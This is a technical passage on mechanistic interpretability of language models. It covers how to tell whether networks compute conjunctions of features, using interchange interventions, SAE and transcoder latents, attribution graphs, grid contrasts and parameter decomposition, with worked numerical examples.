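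These results show what DAS does when a pathway is available, but they do not measure how common such pathways are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps by standard methods relied on neurons outside their usual range. The exception was a restricted form of DAS that could not use the main directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement showed signs of this reliance. However, the check caught at most 2.6% of cases in which a planted pathway kept every neuron within its usual range, so it could easily have missed similar pathways in the unmodified models.

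### Activations that no input produces

Edited activations often lie outside the range that real inputs produce. Grant, Han and colleagues prove this for the simple case of swapping coordinates in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). If the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They also found such departures in practice with DAS, SAE reconstructions and patches based on mean differences. A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate a pathway that is normally inactive.

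The five-step protocol creates unnatural activations by design. If γ is above zero, no real input gives a + b, because the activation for every blue square includes γc. No real input gives a′ + b + γc either, since that is a red square with the interaction component of a blue one. Both are a distance γ from a natural activation, so the risk from using them should be smaller when the interaction component is small.

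An edited activation's distance from its nearest natural neighbour is, on its own, a poor way to tell whether a successful swap used a planted pathway. When Liu and Chen tested this on the pronoun task, the score was 0.21–0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so swaps that used a planted pathway tended to stay closer to natural activations than genuine ones did.

It worked better to limit each later neuron to the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This test scored 0.82–1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their ranges, but 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

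Combining steps 1 and 4 tests the estimates. Together they give a′ + b, the natural activation of a red square, so if the estimates are accurate, the network should respond as it does to a real red square. Removing γc gradually also helps. R3 falls in proportion to the amount removed, whereas an effect that appears suddenly near the end may come from another pathway or from a threshold in the real reader.

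### Other components that compensate

If step 4 has no effect on the output, the network may not use c, or another component may have compensated for its loss. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how much this can matter for whole attention heads. They measured each head's effect both by replacing its output in the original run with its output from an altered prompt and by inserting its original output into the run on the altered prompt. The difference between the two effects is an interaction contrast between the head and the rest of the network.

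In the same name task, inserting the original output of one layer 9 head into the altered run of GPT-2 Small raised the score difference between the names by 2.58. Replacing that head's output in the original run lowered the difference by only 0.29. A researcher who did only the second experiment would think the head unimportant. By contrast, heads that detect a repeated name mattered in the original run but had little effect in the altered one, which had no repeated name for later heads to use.

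Step 4 therefore needs a counterpart that adds γc to an input that lacks it, such as a red circle. For R3 alone, both changes have an effect of γ. If only the addition changes the output, something may be compensating for the removal, although the addition could also have activated a dormant pathway. If only the removal changes the output, the reader may respond to c only when another signal is present.

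Even a large difference between the two experiments doesn't prove that a backup exists. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined four heads that earlier work had described as backups for the name-copying heads. For three of them, disabling the name-copying heads changed their effect by at most 0.02. Another head did behave like a backup, with an effect that grew from 0.05 to 0.31.

Compensation also complicates the comparison between swapping one part and swapping both. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small lowered the score difference by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 in the known circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other heads increase the score difference when the circuit is intact but shift it toward the wrong name when it isn't. Similarly, if step 3 has less effect than steps 1 and 2 together, the cause may be components that oppose each other rather than a later neuron that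 detects blue squares.

Closely matched inputs reduce the problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction shrinks as the two inputs produce more similar activations, and disappears if the later computation is linear between them. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two ways of measuring effects ranked GPT-2's heads almost identically (correlation 0.996). With less similar prompts for the name task, the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15.

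### Parts taken from a biased dictionary

All of these predictions assume that the experimenter has the right vectors for the parts. Decoder directions may not provide them, since an SAE with too few active latents can mix correlated features. Suppose the network has only R1 and an additive code, but the SAE's "square" direction is b + 0.5a because many squares in the training data were blue. Swapping square for circle then removes half of the blue as well:

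| Change | New activation | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | a + b | 2 |
| Swap blue for red | a′ + b | 1 |
| Swap square for circle | 0.5a + b′ | 0.5 |
| Swap both | a′ + b′ − 0.5a | 0 |

The contrast is 2 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, although the network never combines the two properties. The 0.5 comes from the ReLU, which sets the negative amount of blue in the last row to zero. A random change of equal size wouldn't reveal the error, because it would hardly affect R1.

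RAVEL's Iso score would reveal this bias, because swapping the shape should leave the network's response to colour unchanged, but here it halves the response to blue. Estimating the parts from matched inputs instead of the dictionary avoids the bias. For example, the mean activation for blue circles minus the mean for red circles gives a − a′, which is what step 1 has to subtract.

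## Checking which later layers read the conjunction

Removing γc from an activation can show that the output depends on it, but not which later component is responsible. The weights can help identify that component, because every neuron and attention head reads from the residual stream through fixed weights. With vectors for a, b and c, we can calculate how strongly each later component reads them.

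### Projecting a reader's weights onto the parts

Let w be a reader's input weights, including any scaling from the normalisation before it. For the activation h defined earlier, the reader's input is

w·h = xA(w·a) + xB(w·b) + γ·xA·xB(w·c)

The inner products w·a, w·b and w·c measure how sensitive the reader is to blue, to square and to the interaction component. They are 1, 1 and 0 for R2, and 0, 0 and 1 for R3. Both readers are active only on blue squares, so we need their weights to tell them apart.

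The same calculation applies to where an attention head attends. The attention score is the dot product of a query vector q from one token and a key vector from another. The key is a matrix K times the activation h, so for a given query the score is q·(Kh), which is again w·h, with w = Kᵀq.

In a real network these inner products are rarely zero. Among 3,000 neurons with random weights in 768 dimensions, the largest cosine with a given direction would be roughly 0.14. *Circuit Tracing* describes this problem for virtual weights, the inner products between the direction one latent writes and the direction another reads. Some of the largest connect latents that are never active together, so they have no effect on real text. The paper proposes multiplying each virtual weight by E[fₛfₜ]/E[fₜ], where fₛ and fₜ are the activities of the writing and reading latents. For a latent that promotes names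 of games, this removed many meaningless connections. The correction handles inhibition poorly, though, because a latent that always silences another is never active with it.

For a quantity y several layers later, such as the score of a possible next word, the gradient g = ∂y/∂h replaces w. The product g·c predicts how much y changes if c grows slightly, but only near the input where the gradient is taken. On a blue square, R2's gradient is a + b, the same as for a reader that merely adds blue and square, while on a red circle it is zero, so it helps to compare gradients across all four kinds of input. Gradients can also be far too small. As *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out, an attention head that already gives one token nearly all its attention hardly reacts to small changes, even if removing its input would change a lot.

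### A grid of colours and shapes

If an SAE has composite latents for many combinations, one can test a reader without estimating a, b and c at all. Suppose there are latents for all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes, and the latent for colour i and shape j adds the vector dᵢⱼ to the reconstruction. Its weight into a reader is

Wᵢⱼ = w·dᵢⱼ

If each latent only merges its parts, dᵢⱼ is aᵢ + bⱼ, so every weight is a number for the colour plus a number for the shape. To check this, fit a colour term and a shape term to the table. In a complete grid, the best fit is the row mean plus the column mean minus the overall mean, and the remainder is

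Wᵢⱼ − row mean − column mean + overall mean

Take a reader whose weights are 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2 for blue, red and green, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0 for square, circle and triangle. Its weight for "blue square" is 1.1, and all nine remainders are zero. Now suppose that it also reads an interaction component for blue squares, which adds 0.9. The weights become (remainders in brackets):

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
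|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2.0 (0.4) | 0.7 (−0.2) | 0.6 (−0.2) |
| Red | 0.6 (−0.2) | 0.2 (0.1) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| Green | 0.3 (−0.2) | −0.1 (0.1) | −0.2 (0.1) |

If the fit is exact, a linear reader uses only the parts. Any remainder is sensitivity to the conjunction. The remainder for "blue square" is smaller than 0.9 because the fit assigns part of the excess to "blue" and part to "square". With k colours and k shapes, the cell keeps (1 − 1/k)² of the excess, which is 25% for two of each, 44% for three of each, as here, and 81% for ten of each.

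Each decoder direction has to be multiplied by its latent's typical activity to give the vector dᵢⱼ its natural length. Otherwise the test can give a nonzero contrast even in an additive code. Suppose the vector for blue has length 2, all other parts have length 1, and the reader responds only to squares. With decoder directions of length 1, the reader's weight is 0.45 for "blue square" and 0.71 for "red square", although it doesn't respond to colour. The weights for both circles are zero, so the contrast is −0.26. A separate "square" latent that supplies half of b does no harm if every composite in the square column lacks that half, because the column term absorbs the difference.

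The grid describes only a reader's input. R2's input weights fit an additive model perfectly because they are a + b, and the conjunction appears only after R2 applies its threshold. A second grid, made from the reader's output on real inputs, is therefore also needed. R1 is additive in both grids, R2 only in the first, and R3 in neither.

### Do both vocabularies give the same attributions?

One objection to this whole inquiry comes from the view, discussed earlier, that interpretability is translation. On that view, latents for red squares, red circles and red triangles should together have the same effect on a reader as "red".

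This is nearly right for a linear reader of an additive code. On a red square, the composite contributes w·a(red) + w·b(square), the same as the two parts together. We can also recover the differences between colours from the table of composites, since blue exceeded red by 0.5 in every column before we added 0.9. Only the absolute levels are undetermined, because adding 0.1 to every colour and subtracting 0.1 from every shape would leave the table unchanged.

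The objection fails when the reader uses c. In the table above, changing red to blue adds 0.5 for a circle or a triangle but 1.4 for a square. The average effect is 0.8, which is wrong for all three shapes and would change if squares became more common. Adding one number for colour to one for shape cannot reproduce the table, so here the composites, or a separate latent for c, describe the network better.

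A threshold causes a different mismatch. Removing a "blue square" latent lowers R2 from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. Removing only blue or only square does the same, so the parts' separate effects add up to 2. Multiplying activities by gradients would hide this mismatch, because it assigns 1 to each part and 2 to the composite. With that method, the two vocabularies agree whenever they describe the same activation, whatever the reader does beyond its threshold.

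### Sums that end in 5

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced several conjunctions to the later layers that read them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents to draw attribution graphs. The nodes are active latents, input tokens, possible outputs, and error terms for what the transcoder doesn't explain. The value of an edge between two latents is the first latent's activity multiplied by its weight into the second, and this weight includes routes through attention heads. The attention patterns stay fixed, so the edges into a latent add up to its input.

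For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one part of the graph estimates the size of the answer, while another works out its last digit. Latents for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a latent for the pair, labelled "_6 + _9", which promotes latents for a sum ending in 5. The estimate and the last digit together give 95. The researchers measured the latents on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they know exactly when each is active on this task.

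Some intermediate step of this kind is necessary because a reader that takes its input only from the separate numbers can't respond to 1+4 and 2+3 without also responding to 1+3 or 2+4. Similarly, a sum of name vectors can't single out Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. *Circuit Tracing* calls this the parallelogram constraint, and the grid test uses the same arithmetic.

In an idealised grid, each of the 100 pairs of last digits has its own latent, whose weight into "sum ends in 5" is 1 if the pair's sum ends in 5 and 0 otherwise. Every row and column contains exactly one 1, so all the row and column means are 0.1. The additive fit is therefore 0.1 everywhere and explains none of the variation. In practice, four pairs are enough for a test. *Circuit Tracing* reports that latents for 6+9 and 7+8 both feed latents that promote a number ending in 5. The recombined pairs, 6+8 and 7+9, end in 4 and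 6. If neither feeds the later latent, the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, whereas it would be zero for a latent that adds a separate contribution from each digit.

Interventions largely support the graph. *Circuit Tracing* set groups of latents to the negative of their original activity. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the pair latent and the later steps for the last digit, but left the estimate mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, though by the same logic it should have given 92, so the exact digits may be partly luck. Suppressing the pair latents spread the answer over a range of five numbers.

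The "_6 + _9" latent is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it is active where an observation began at minute 6 and previous ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be 45. It is also active in citations of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. That year is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9", Haiku predicted 1998. Suppressing the latent had a weak direct effect on the output but a strong indirect effect through the latents for the sum, so those latents are its main readers.

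Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The latents for 4+5 promote the answer 9 by default, but they also feed other latents that use 9 as an intermediate result.

This reuse is good evidence against a dictionary artifact. A latent that existed only because two digits often appear side by side would be unlikely to respond to a journal's volume number and founding year. But swapping "_6 + _9" for "_9 + _9" replaces everything the latent writes, which might include plain copies of the digits. A stricter experiment would add only the sum of the decoder vectors for 6+9 and 7+8 minus the sum of those for 6+8 and 7+9. Copies of the digits would cancel, and the remainder should promote 5 and suppress 4 and 6.

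### The capital of Texas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", the word "capital" activates "say a capital", and both feed a latent labelled "say Austin". There is also a shortcut that doesn't depend on this chain.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" latents, the "Texas" and "say Austin" latents weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that weren't capitals. Replacing the "Texas" latents with "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland produced "Sacramento". The replacement sometimes had to be much stronger when the new place wasn't a US state.

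These results confirm that Haiku represents the state as an intermediate step toward the answer. They are weaker evidence of a conjunction, because adding separate scores would have much the same effect without any component that detects "Texas AND capital". Suppose "Texas" adds 3 to the score of every Texan city and "capital" adds 3 to every state capital. Austin then scores 6, Houston and Sacramento 3, and Los Angeles 0. If these are the only options, Austin has a probability of 91%. Without "Texas", Austin and Sacramento each have a probability of 48%, and with "California" instead, Sacramento becomes the most likely answer.

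The example also shows why the contrast should use scores instead of probabilities. Austin's score has a contrast of zero (6 − 3 − 3 + 0), but converting scores to probabilities creates a contrast of 0.20 (0.91 − 0.48 − 0.48 + 0.25). For Haiku, one could measure the score of "Austin" with each combination of Texas or California and "capital" or "largest city". A clear contrast in those scores would be evidence that some step needs both the state and the relation.

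### How much of this comes from the transcoder

Transcoders can merge parts just as SAEs do, and *Circuit Tracing* contains one sign that its latents are too narrow. The researchers found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no latent was active on all twelve. Latents also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. The researchers therefore grouped similar latents by hand, though Lindsey and colleagues did so before measuring the effects of their interventions.

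The addition circuit needs a conjunction, but it need not use one unit per pair of digits. *Circuit Tracing* discusses work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers partly with periodic functions, like positions on a clock. For last digits i and j, the function

cos(2π(i + j − 5)/10)

is highest when the sum ends in 5. By the usual formula for the cosine of a sum, it needs only two products, each of a number that depends on i and a number that depends on j. Its row and column means are all zero, so an additive fit explains nothing here either. A transcoder could still imitate such an MLP with a separate latent for each pair, because only one of them would have to be active at a time. The grid test can therefore show that "sum ends in 5" depends on both digits together, without showing that "_6 + _9" is the network's own unit.

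The transcoder also may not imitate the network's steps faithfully. After a change to one layer, the transcoder-based model and the real one responded similarly in the next layer (a cosine of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Lindsey and colleagues hold latents fixed in a way that guarantees some intervention results, so they place most weight on changes in the real model's output. They found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their examples from those.

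In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire applied the method to a task whose mechanism was partly known. GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had earlier found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones, so their effect depends jointly on the starting year and the candidate answer. Of the 589,824 latents in Goodfire's transcoder, the most influential one for the answer "18" promoted late years, especially those above 60, regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another latent was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and it promoted answers between about 10 and 30.

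Many latents of this second kind could together imitate a general "later than" rule, each covering a small part of it. A sparsity penalty might produce such latents by breaking up a broader mechanism. However, Goodfire selected the latents with a single prompt about 1711 and then picked the clearest by hand, which favours latents that work near that year.

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since jointly published replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, an interpretability research platform. An open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, computes the graphs for models with trained transcoders and lets users set latents to any value. These tools make grid tests on open models much easier, but a replication with another sparse transcoder would have the same bias towards merging.

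### Training a dictionary on the network's output

Another approach is to take the readers into account while training the dictionary. An end-to-end SAE replaces the activation x with its reconstruction x̂, runs the rest of the network, and minimises

loss = D(original output, output with x̂) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

where D measures how much the next-word probabilities change. This corrects one fault of ordinary SAEs, which can leave out a weak interaction component even if a later neuron amplifies it. Suppose a small error of size e along c changes the output enough to cost g²e². The loss for a latent with activity s that supplies γc is then

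g²(γ − s)² + λs

so the latent is worth keeping if γ exceeds λ/(2g²), instead of λ/2. With g = 10, a component 100 times smaller can survive. A by-product that nothing reads has g = 0, and the SAE does best to ignore it.

However, end-to-end training doesn't stop the dictionary from merging colour and shape. A dictionary of parts and a dictionary of composites both reconstruct the coloured shapes exactly, so neither changes the output, even in a network that has only R1. The sparsity penalty therefore still favours the composites. Transcoders use information from more than one layer, as do crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers from one set of latents. Researchers who consider both methods a step in the right direction concede that the ordinary versions have the same problem.

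Penalising connections between the latents of different layers looks more promising. With three colours and three shapes, six later latents that each read one part need 18 connections from a dictionary of composites but only 6 from a dictionary of parts, so the penalty would favour parts. If there are instead nine later latents that each need one particular pair, they require 9 connections from composites and 18 from parts, and the penalty would favour composites.

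Training only on the output also leaves a dictionary freer to use different steps from the network's. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* trained transcoders end to end and replaced all four MLPs of a small language model with them. Among transcoders trained on the original activations, the best raised the model's prediction loss by only 0.18 when given those activations. When transcoders trained this way instead received activations altered by the earlier transcoders, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on altered activations did badly on the original ones, because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating each MLP. End-to-end training also made transcoders less reproducible. Per-layer transcoders from different seeds had an average best-match cosine of 0.44 after end-to-end training, compared with 0.81 after ordinary training.

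### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition starts from the readers. Early versions split the network into components as large as the network itself, which took a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a cheaper version, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied it to a small transformer and one layer of GPT-2 Small. Adversarial parameter decomposition, the latest version, writes each weight matrix as

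W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the piece uᵢvᵢᵀ reads the direction vᵢ and writes the direction uᵢ. A second network predicts which pieces matter for each token. Training then switches off the others, wholly or partly, in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do the most damage, and penalises any change in the output.

This requirement favors separate pieces for the parts when separate neurons read them. In R1, one neuron reads blue and another reads square. A composite piece for blue squares could read a + b and write half of that sum to each neuron, which gives both neurons the correct input of 1 on a blue square. On a blue circle, the same piece would write 0.5 to both neurons, including the square neuron, which should be silent. The piece is supposed to be irrelevant there, so leaving it on must not change the output, but it does. Separate pieces for blue and square avoid this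 problem.

In a network with R2, one neuron reads a + b. A single piece can represent that neuron's weights, and the piece matters only on blue squares because the neuron is inactive on other inputs. The method should therefore give different results for R1 and R2 even if the activations are identical, which no SAE trained on those activations can do.

The published evidence is only indirectly relevant to this argument because it concerns general latents that split into narrower ones. The researchers compared small and large decompositions of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the latents in a small per-layer transcoder, 57% had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times as large. For parameter decomposition, the figure was 2.7% when they compared the smallest run with one that had eight times its capacity. A direct test would use networks with known R1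 and R2 readers and check whether the method finds two pieces in one and a single piece in the other.

Some pieces of the trained model depend on a conjunction. Several pieces in layer 2 respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. When the researchers changed the write direction of one of them to promote the letter "o", the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This is some evidence that the piece responds selectively to a character in a particular context, but it doesn't show how later layers used the original write direction, because the edit replaced it. The researchers chose this example because a few pieces seemed to handle only emoticons, so it is probably cleaner than most.

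In attention layers, the decomposition lists conjunctions explicitly. Leaving aside the tokens' positions, an attention score is a sum over pairs of pieces:

score = Σ (v₍q₎·h₍query₎)(u₍q₎·u₍k₎)(v₍k₎·h₍key₎)

One query piece in layer 1 responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key piece responds to "it". Their product detects such a verb and "it" together, although each piece still responds to its own part.

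Other pieces contribute separately to the same output without forming a conjunction. To close an angle bracket in a short prompt, the model uses two MLP pieces in different layers. With both intact, the probability of the closing bracket is 0.547. Removing one or the other lowers it to 0.158 or 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The two effects add almost exactly in log-odds, where the sum of the separate drops minus the joint drop is only −0.03. In probability, the same difference is 0.19, which looks like an interaction.

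The method has substantial weaknesses. A 20-step search for harmful combinations of supposedly irrelevant pieces changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.83 (the measure used in training), but a 320-step search changed it by 40. Across seeds, the read directions had an average best-match cosine of only 0.52. The researchers suspect that many equally good decompositions may exist. In a summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they nevertheless describe the approach as more or less ready for larger models.

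Distinguishing R1 from R2 in such a model also requires knowing how the pieces interact at each neuron's threshold. So far the researchers have measured only how often two pieces send strong input to the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs overlap little, but a few pieces overlap with almost all the others. The measure doesn't show whether the overlap affects the output.
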